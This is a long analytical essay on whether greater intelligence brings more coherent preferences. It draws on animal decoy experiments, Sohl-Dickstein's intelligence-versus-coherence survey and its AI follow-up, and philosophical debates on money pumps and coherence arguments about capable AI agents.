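People respond to features of a choice that a simpler animal would ignore. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People often turn down $1 out of $10 because they find the offer unfair. Jensen, Call and Tomasello devised a version for chimpanzees in 2007, and the animals almost always accepted any offer above zero. Stanovich also cites an experiment that used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of people's prefrontal cortex, which made them accept more low offers.

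People also value some acts for what they symbolize. Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election. Under expected utility theory, the value of voting is that chance multiplied by the benefit of the better result, which is tiny. The voter may still vote because voting expresses what kind of citizen they are, and they might be just as keen to vote if the chance fell by half.

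Finally, people have preferences about their own preferences, and as far as anyone knows, jays do not. Stanovich describes a smoker, John, who prefers smoking to not smoking but wishes he preferred the opposite. If John throws away his cigarettes every morning and buys another packet every evening, he loses the price of a packet a day.

Neither refusing the dollar nor voting is clearly incoherent. Someone who would always rather see both players get nothing than accept a nine-to-one split has consistent preferences about how people divide money. They look inconsistent only to a researcher who assumes they care about nothing but money and later sees them pick up a dollar in the street. Similarly, if having voted is an outcome with its own utility, the voter may be maximizing expected utility. John's behaviour is harder to describe as coherent, because he keeps paying for things he throws out.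 But his preferences may just change between morning and evening, and hunger can change a starling's preferences too.

Zilhão objects that Stanovich conflates Kacelnik's three meanings of rationality. Biologists' models of foraging have shown that serving fitness doesn't guarantee consistent choice in any species. Stanovich assumes that animals whose behaviour serves their fitness will normally choose consistently, so he attributes people's inconsistency to something peculiar to them, the complexity of human thought. Redescribing the options can make an animal's choices look consistent, but this works for people too. Zilhão concludes that birds, rats and chimpanzees are no more consistent than humans.

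The objection removes Stanovich's main reason for expecting animals to be consistent, but it doesn't show that they are as inconsistent as people. To find out, researchers would have to give different species the same kind of choice. Comparing results from separate experiments is a poor substitute, because the rate of intransitive choices was measured for groups of worms but for individual people choosing lotteries, and both rates depend on which options the researchers picked.

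### Decoys in monkeys, apes and people

The decoy test comes closest to a fair comparison, because an experimenter can offer almost any animal two foods and then add a third. Decoys change the choices of slime moulds, bees, birds and frogs. The results for other primates conflict, as Marini, Colaiuda and colleagues (2024), in *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making*, show in a list of six earlier studies:

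| Animals | Number tested | Choice | Effect of the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaques | 7 | Larger of two shapes | Towards the similar option |
| Capuchins | 7 | Foods | None |
| Rhesus macaques | 7 | Computer tasks | None |
| Great apes | 32 | Foods | None |
| Capuchins | 13 | Foods | Towards the similar option |
| Capuchins | 14 | Foods | Towards or away, depending on the food |

In the first macaque study, the monkeys had to find the larger of two rectangles, one upright and one on its side. A smaller third rectangle made them more accurate when it had the same orientation as the larger of the two, and less accurate when it had the same orientation as the other. These were mistakes about size, so they don't show that the monkeys' preferences were inconsistent. In *Exploring decoy effects on computerized task preferences in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (Parrish, Afrifa and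 Beran, 2018), macaques chose which task to do, and a decoy made no substantial difference.

The largest study is *Disentangling Great Apes' Decoy-Effect Bias in a Food Choice Task* (Sánchez-Amaro, Altınok and colleagues, 2019). The decoy was worse than one of two foods, but the apes generally didn't choose that food more often when the decoy was present. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues suggest that great apes may lack the biases that cause decoy effects in people, at least when choosing between two types of food. Bees and slime moulds do respond to decoys, which doesn't fit Stanovich's view that human complexity is to blame, though the ape result would.

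The apes and monkeys may also have liked one food too much for a decoy to change their choices much. In a standard model of noisy choice, a decoy strong enough to raise an option's share from 50% to 62% would raise a share of 95% to only 97%, and a small study would almost certainly miss that increase. Research on people has found that decoys work best when the two main options are about equally attractive, but most of the early primate studies didn't accurately measure the animals' preferences beforehand.

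Two later studies tested how an inferior option affects capuchins' choices. In the first, by Watzek and Brosnan, the monkeys were about twice as likely to choose their preferred food when an inferior option was also available. In the second, *Context-effect bias in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.)*, Marini, Boschetti and colleagues (2022) first offered each monkey two pieces of a food it liked, such as dried plum, against between one and eight pieces of a food it liked less. This showed roughly how many pieces of the second food were worth two of the first. The researchers then added a decoy containing half the amount of one of the two options.

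A decoy made from the preferred food drew the monkeys towards the full portion of that food. Marini and colleagues report that this effect disappeared when the monkeys had to choose quickly. It also weakens or disappears in people under time pressure, which suggests that both species compare the options and that this takes time. A decoy made from the less-preferred food seemed to put the monkeys off the full portion of that food, although the evidence for this is preliminary. The reason may be that the first decoy was only one piece smaller than its full portion of two, while the second was four pieces smaller than its full portion of eight and so much less like it.

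People's responses to decoys vary as well. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) describes the effect as robust when people choose things they value but inconsistent when they judge shapes, with some studies finding the reverse effect. Other researchers doubt that decoys have much influence outside the laboratory.

Even among children, which age group is more consistent depends on the test. In the budget experiment with snacks and drinks, eleven-year-olds were more consistent than seven-year-olds. But *The development of the asymmetrically dominated decoy effect in young children* (Zhen and Yu, 2016) found that decoys affected five- and seven-year-olds in a simple perceptual task, but not three-year-olds. The youngest children may have chosen too erratically for a small shift to be visible, or they may not yet have been comparing the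 options in the way that makes a decoy work. If the second explanation is right, a more capable mind can be less consistent on this test because it takes more of the available options into account.

So these experiments don't support a ranking of primates by coherence. The apes may have seemed consistent only because they had a favourite food. A better experiment would match the options in value for each individual, then give apes, monkeys and people the same foods-and-portions test.

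### Ranking 60 entities

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein instead asked people he knew to judge how intelligent and how coherent various things are. He wanted to test an assumption he saw behind some fears about AI, that a much more intelligent system would also pursue a single goal much more consistently. Humans seemed to him to be a counterexample, since we are apparently the smartest animals but constantly undermine our own plans.

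The 14 participants all had or were working towards a PhD, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of non-human organisms, well-known people, human institutions and machine-learning models, which made 60 entities in total. Five participants, including the one who had listed the organisms, then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell anyone his hypothesis, shuffled the starting order for each person, and didn't have anyone rank the entities by both qualities.

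He asked the first group to judge each entity's capability and, as far as possible, to ignore how effectively it used that capability. He phrased the question about coherence in three ways: how well one could explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimize "a single fixed utility function", how well its behaviour fit "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and to what degree it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

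Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings and plotted intelligence and coherence against each other. Among living things, those that ranked higher for intelligence generally ranked lower for coherence. The same was true among institutions and among machine-learning models. Living things also ranked as far more coherent than machine-learning models of similar intelligence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the trend was still large compared with the standard errors of the average rankings. The trend is therefore unlikely to be just noise, but it's still unclear what the raters were judging. If six people interpret a question differently, their average ranking may not reflect any one interpretation. He calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive.

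### What the raters may have been judging

Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that people may call behaviour incoherent when they can't follow it. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because it is smarter and we understand fewer of its actions. McNamara's forager would also look incoherent to anyone who didn't know how quickly each food disappears.

The wording also favours creatures that do one simple thing. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 critique of later work on the same idea, points out that the three versions of the question don't mean the same thing. The first two suggest having one well-defined aim, so a thermostat scores higher than Google. The third is about whether something's parts work against each other. A person with a career, three children and a garden has no single simple aim, but may look after all of these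 without neglecting one for another.

A creature that does only a few things also has fewer opportunities to contradict itself. Three foods make one trio that could form a cycle, while 60 foods make 34,220. If an animal's choices formed a cycle in one trio out of every thousand, it would probably have no cycles among three foods but about 34 among 60. The survey didn't give raters a stated set of options to judge, so a rater who thinks of examples of inconsistency will find more of them in the animal with the varied diet, even if both animals are equally consistent about any three foods.

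Fame may have produced part of the trend among people and institutions. An organization can become well known either because it is very capable or because it pursues one aim persistently. Among famous organizations, the less capable ones would then tend to be more persistent, even if the two qualities are unrelated among organizations in general. Fame can't easily explain the results for other species. The list of people also included only those of about average intelligence or above, because the participant who drew it up didn't want to name anyone as unusually stupid.

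Sohl-Dickstein suggests replacing these opinions with measurements. For animals, intelligence could be brain size relative to body size, and incoherence could be the share of a limited resource, such as time or food, that the animal spends on things not directly linked to survival and reproduction. This would be more objective, but it would measure how well behaviour serves fitness rather than how consistent it is. A celibate monk who spent every day in prayer would look very incoherent by this measure, although one goal might explain nearly everything he did. Researchers would also have to decide whether to count play and courtship displays as incoherence.

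Even if the raters were right, less coherent creatures could be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly an entity's total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. Suppose one animal has a capability of 10 and uses 90% of it coherently, while another has a capability of 100 and uses 50%. Their effectiveness is 9 and 50, so the second animal is less coherent but more than five times as effective. He therefore accepts that effectiveness may rise with intelligence while coherence falls, and thinks researchers should measure effectiveness directly.

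### Inconsistent errors in AI models

Sohl-Dickstein also co-wrote a follow-up on AI models, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models the same task many times and divided the models' errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. They define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on half its attempts and 1.0 on the rest. Its average is 0.8, so its squared bias and variance are both 0.04, and its error-incoherence is one half. In reasoning models from 2025, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions but the same or higher on the hardest ones.

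According to the critique, the paper overstated its results on size, and a model that made hardly any errors could still have a high score. A member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and the revised paper uses the narrower term. Scoring high on the measure is different from being open to a Dutch book. A model that always gave both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 would have an error-incoherence of zero, because its errors never varied, but a bookmaker could sell it tickets on both outcomes at a sure profit. A model that played rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability would vary a great deal without giving its opponent any advantage.

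## The argument that intelligence removes incoherence

The raters in Sohl-Dickstein's survey judged that more intelligent creatures are less coherent. An older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, leads to the opposite expectation. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* presents it as a claim about any highly capable agent. In outline, it runs:

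1. An agent that breaks the rules of coherent preference or belief will, in some situations, do something that leaves it worse off than another option it had.
2. Any process strong and general enough to produce a highly capable agent tends to remove such behaviour, if a better alternative is easy to find.
3. If a human can predict a particular inconsistency, the better alternative is easy to find, so a more capable agent can find it too. If the inconsistency is large enough for humans to care about, it does enough damage to be worth removing.
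4. Humans therefore can't predict any specific, sizeable inconsistency in such an agent, and should expect it to act as if it were coherent.

For example, someone with a cyclic preference among three cities might pay $50 each for taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco, on to San Jose and back to Berkeley. They don't need to know any decision theory to see that they have wasted $150. Natural selection has a similar effect, without any understanding, whenever waste reduces the number of offspring. AI Impacts gives a more modest version of the argument, in which agents become only approximately coherent.

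Arbital lists several ways the argument could fail. An inconsistency might do no damage, so removing it wouldn't be worth any effort. The process that produces the agent might overlook one kind of inconsistency, but the argument would fail only if the agent also left it in place when improving itself. Or someone might build a capable agent by applying enormous computing power to a fixed method and then prevent the agent from changing itself.

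Much of the debate since then has taken place on forums. *Coherence Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists 25 posts from December 2018 to June 2024. In one discussion, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, wrote that no process can prepare an agent for every environment, and that tolerating an inconsistency may take fewer resources than the thinking needed to remove it.

Living things fit several of these exceptions. A bird may never meet anyone who exploits its cyclic preference among berries, and a forager whose habits suit foods that disappear may be wasteful only in a laboratory where food never runs out. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect coherence from organisms as they are. It is more relevant to what would happen if they became much more capable.

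### Coherence relative to an observer

The argument doesn't conclude that capable agents are perfectly coherent, because perfect coherence would take unlimited computation. For example, a perfectly coherent agent must give every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks there is an even chance that 1,007 is prime and pays 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it is. A bookmaker who knows that 1,007 is 19 times 53 can sell that ticket without risk, but one who can't factor the number can't be sure of a profit. Some questions are too hard for any human bookmaker to answer.

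One commenter in the debate uses this relative sense, calling an agent coherent to you if you can't find a series of bets or trades that makes a sure profit from it. The commenter adds that such an agent must be at least as coherent as you are, but that doesn't follow. No trader can exploit a slime mould that never trades, yet a decoy still changes its choice between foods. You might also fail to exploit someone just because you don't know their preferences.

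Arbital gives an example of an inconsistency that even a very capable agent might not avoid. The agent might say 0.6 when asked how likely a theorem is to be true, but 0.7 when asked how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true, because the lemma suggests a proof. The conflict is easy to see afterwards, but to predict it, an observer would have to know that the lemma was useful and that the agent wouldn't think of it alone.

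The argument is hard to test on living things because the observers have all been human. Cohen and colleagues predicted an inconsistency in worms before they found it, and Tversky and Kahneman designed the Linda question to bring out the conjunction fallacy. Neither result counts against the argument, which applies only to agents more capable than the observer. The argument does imply that a capuchin couldn't plan a money pump against an experimenter, which is surely true, but we can learn very little from it about how coherent experimenters are.

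### Where the pressure would come from

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways an abstract argument could change a real creature. An agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences, whatever produces the agent may have an incentive to make it more coherent, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. The people who corrected their prices after losing to a money pump are an example of the first. For organisms, the second and third are nearly the same, because selection shapes a species through the success of some of its members over others.

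Shah showed that any behaviour fits some utility function, but Grace argues that agents can still come under this pressure, because the pressure depends on what an agent actually wants, not on what an observer could suppose it wants. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the couple who disagree have a reason to change, and they will probably drive off eventually.

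In another of her examples, an assistant buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, then upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for a membership whose morning classes you can't attend. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the assistant enjoys talking to salespeople. But if it wants you to have a good membership and to keep your money, it has a reason to change how it weighs quality against price.

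Grace expects an agent that becomes coherent to keep values close to its original ones. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls would probably settle on about 12. It probably wouldn't start to crave one exact sequence of trades, although that would be coherent too. It would also pursue its original aims more effectively, because it would waste fewer balls.

She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and concedes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. People still make Allais's inconsistent choices, for instance. Reform may take a lot of effort for a mind that can't easily alter itself, and other pressures may oppose it, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal. A commenter on her essay adds that an agent may find it easier to block one money pump than to fix the preferences behind it. People seem to do this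 when they learn to ask less for long-shot bets or to ignore unsolicited offers, and they then have much less reason to become coherent.

### Would an incoherent agent want to be coherent?

Later in 2021, Grace raised a puzzle about self-reform. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They are willing to swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, which leaves them a dollar poorer after two swaps they considered fair. But those judgements also imply that $1 is as good as $2, so it isn't obvious that they have lost anything by their own standards. If the inconsistency spreads until everything seems equally good, becoming less coherent will seem as good as becoming more coherent.

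Grace notes that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to regard everything as equally good, and her impression is that they become more coherent with time. Experiments support that impression, at least for people who face the same choices repeatedly. The reason may be that people give more weight to a direct comparison, such as preferring $2 to $1, than to a conclusion that follows only from a chain of swaps. But an agent doesn't have to respond this way. The student Lichtenstein interviewed admitted he was losing money and still rejected every change she raised.

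The puzzle doesn't arise for natural selection, which works regardless of what the creature wants. A bird that wastes food will tend to leave fewer young, however it feels about the waste. But selection favours fitness rather than coherence, so it could make a creature less consistent, as it would in McNamara's model, where the fittest animal chooses in a cycle.

### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the claim that incoherence leads to loss. He argues that none of the well-known theorems cited for this claim shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or do something plainly worse than it could have done. The standard theorem on expected utility identifies which preferences a utility function can represent, and doesn't concern losses. Dutch book results apply only to losses that arise from beliefs. The complete class theorem links maximizing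 expected utility to avoiding policies that are plainly worse than others, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

An agent with incomplete preferences has a gap between some options, which is different from indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot you add a dollar to. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose after you add a dollar to the egg.

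Such a gap seems to allow a money pump. Suppose Maria has the egg and $100. She has no preference between that and the album, or between the album and the egg alone, but she naturally prefers the egg with $100 to the egg alone. A trader makes her two offers:

| | Maria has | Trader offers | If she judges each swap separately | If she remembers what she gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | Egg and $100 | Album | May accept | May accept |
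| Second offer | Album | Egg alone | May accept | Refuses |
| Possible result | | | Egg alone | Album |

If she accepts both offers, she has lost $100 for nothing. Thornley's remedy is a rule against taking anything worse than an option already turned down. The egg alone is worse than the egg with $100, so Maria refuses it and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred the egg alone to the album. By contrast, someone with cyclic preferences can stop trading only by turning down something they prefer to what they have.

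Thornley shows that this rule defeats every money pump that depends on incomplete preferences, and never makes the agent choose against a preference. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can work backwards from them. Without that foresight, Maria might give up the egg and $100 and then find that every remaining option was worse, so she couldn't follow the rule.

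One commenter replied with a small theorem of the kind Thornley said was missing. If an agent puts a price on every swap, and no series of swaps can return it to its starting point with less money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. The commenter agreed that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

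Some people seem to have gaps in their preferences. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, 20 people declined all five times to choose between the same two lotteries, even though this could cost them a fee. An indifferent person could have avoided the fee by picking either lottery.

Gaps also make behaviour harder to interpret. After giving up the egg and $100, Maria will keep the album when the trader offers her the egg alone. If she had never owned the $100, she might have taken the egg. To an experimenter who didn't know what she had given up, her choices would look inconsistent.

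### Values that depend on the situation

In 2023 DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, objected more broadly that minds that evolve or learn don't turn into maximizers of one fixed utility function, and wouldn't choose to. DragonGod would refuse a pill that turned its taker into such a maximizer. On this view, an animal's values are influences on its decisions. Particular situations trigger these influences, and experience strengthens or weakens them. Play, friendship and love helped our ancestors leave descendants, but we value them for their own sake, and more in some situations than in others. DragonGod also asks why evolution didn't produce animals that maximize a single fixed function if doing so is best.

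The condition DragonGod rejects is stronger than coherence, because someone whose preferences change between breakfast and dinner can have coherent preferences at both times. DragonGod also accepts that people try to avoid options that are plainly worse for them, and thinks this affects how they act on their changeable values but doesn't replace those values.

One commenter replied that such a mind would still reorganize its values once it saw that they conflicted, to get more of what it wanted. The commenter argued that animals aren't counterexamples because they can't rewrite their own minds. DragonGod objected that this reasoning is circular because it assumes that a fixed utility function would serve changeable values better.

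Another commenter argued that coherence tends to spread within a mind, because parts that cooperate get their way more often than parts that obstruct one another. The commenter also asked whether people would take a pill that made them slightly more coherent. Many who refused DragonGod's pill might accept this one, since it would save them some wasted effort without replacing what they care about.

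Even a mind that wanted to make its preferences coherent might find it difficult. One natural way to repair cyclic preferences is to find the ranking that reverses the fewest of them. But 20 options have more than two quintillion possible rankings, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case.

Minds that don't reform themselves might still build something more coherent. A commenter pointed out that humans are already designing new kinds of AI systems, which could pursue fixed goals even if humans don't. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design such a system directly. Engineers can produce capable systems only by training them, and training, like evolution, produces changeable values. The commenter thought engineers could eventually get around this by having a capable system propose plans and carrying out whichever scored best on a fixed standard. Even if humans built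 perfectly coherent successors, that wouldn't make humans themselves more coherent.

### Does coherence apply to real agents?

Richard Ngo, who objected to calling *E. coli* an approximate maximizer, doubts that coherence is well defined for real agents. In the textbook theory, coherence is a property of all the preferences an agent has at one moment, including preferences between gambles that nobody will ever offer, but an observer sees only a limited number of actions, spread over time.

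In 2019 Ngo considered two ways to extend the theory to such actions. One is to assume that agents care about the state of the world at each moment. The taxi passenger is then incoherent, as the argument requires. But this assumption rules out reasonable goals about longer periods. An author might want at least one person to read their book every year for the next thousand years. A musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

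Alternatively, we can assume that agents care about whole histories. This allows for the author and the musician, but the taxi passenger then also counts as coherent, since the passenger may simply like going in circles. Nobody returns to exactly the same state anyway. The passenger comes home slightly older and with new memories. We ignore these differences because they seem unimportant, but the mathematics does not determine which differences to ignore.

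Wei Dai suggested treating two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes agents is likely to distinguish between them. Such processes are unlikely to distinguish between the random patterns a twitching creature might follow, so nobody could defend the creature as maximizing the pattern it happened to produce. If natural selection were the only process that mattered, we would group histories by their effect on fitness. One reply was that the argument would then depend on which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorems would add little.

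In response to Grace's essay, Ngo compared expected utility to the health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points run out. Health points are related to real health, and one could prove theorems about them. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver to maximize health points would make little progress. A commenter replied that proving doctors should rank patients by something like health points would still be a great advance. Ngo agreed that such a proof could help doctors set priorities, but thought that utility gives people a false sense of understanding how minds work.

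His objection is strongest against claims about everything an agent does, and weaker against experiments such as Waite's on jays, which fix the options in advance. But the question of whether a cleverer jay would be more coherent in general is too vague to answer unless someone specifies which choices to compare.

### Approximate coherence and its price

If nobody can be fully coherent, it may still be worth getting closer. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes results by Julia Staffel and others that support this for degrees of belief. Take the person who gave thunder a probability of 0.20 and thunder with rain 0.30. The nearest coherent judgements are 0.25 and 0.25, but moving only halfway, to 0.225 and 0.275, already helps:

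| | Thunder and rain | Thunder, no rain | No thunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared error at first | 1.130 | 0.730 | 0.130 |
| Total squared error halfway | 1.126 | 0.676 | 0.126 |

The judgements become more accurate whatever the weather, and the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee falls from 0.10 to 0.05. On a range of accuracy measures, anyone with incoherent probabilities becomes more accurate by moving straight towards the nearest coherent ones. The direction matters because probabilities of 0.90 and 0.90 would also be coherent, but their error would be 1.62 if there were no thunder.

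Thorstad accepts these results but argues that they leave out how people arrive at their beliefs. Someone with limited time has to choose a method of thinking, and the more coherent method may give worse answers. He illustrates this with three cars:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car is consistent, but would give up a star and a half of safety to save $400. Suppose the buyer instead ignores price differences of less than $1,000 and chooses the safer car when prices are that close, which is the kind of rule that can produce Tversky's cycle. The buyer now takes A over B and B over C, which seems sensible. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so the buyer takes C over A, completing a cycle.

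The buyer could avoid the cycle by putting a price on safety. At $1,000 a star, A is the best car, B is second and C is last. Thorstad replies that people often can't consider all the relevant information. This reply is unconvincing when the buyer is comparing three cars on two features, but more plausible when there are dozens of features and little time.

Judgements of fact can have the same problem. Someone who wants to know which of two cities is larger might stop at the first clue that favours one of them, such as having an airport. Waiting until one city is two clues ahead would probably be more accurate, but with three cities it can produce judgements of size that form a cycle.

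A person can also become inconsistent by switching between methods of choosing. In another of Thorstad's examples, a shopper compares two cereals, chooses the muesli and then buys it every week out of habit. The muesli boxes gradually shrink and their price rises. One week the shopper compares the cereals again and switches to granola, although neither cereal has changed since the week before. The week before, the shopper would have bought the muesli even if the granola had been ten cents cheaper. The shopper could avoid the inconsistency by never comparing again, but would then keep buying what is now the worse cereal.

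Greater intelligence could increase or reduce coherence. If comparing cereals took no effort, the shopper could do it every week and would switch as soon as the granola became the better choice. But someone with more mental capacity may use it to take on new and harder decisions, which also require shortcuts. An organism could therefore become more coherent over the choices it already faces while making the new ones less consistently.
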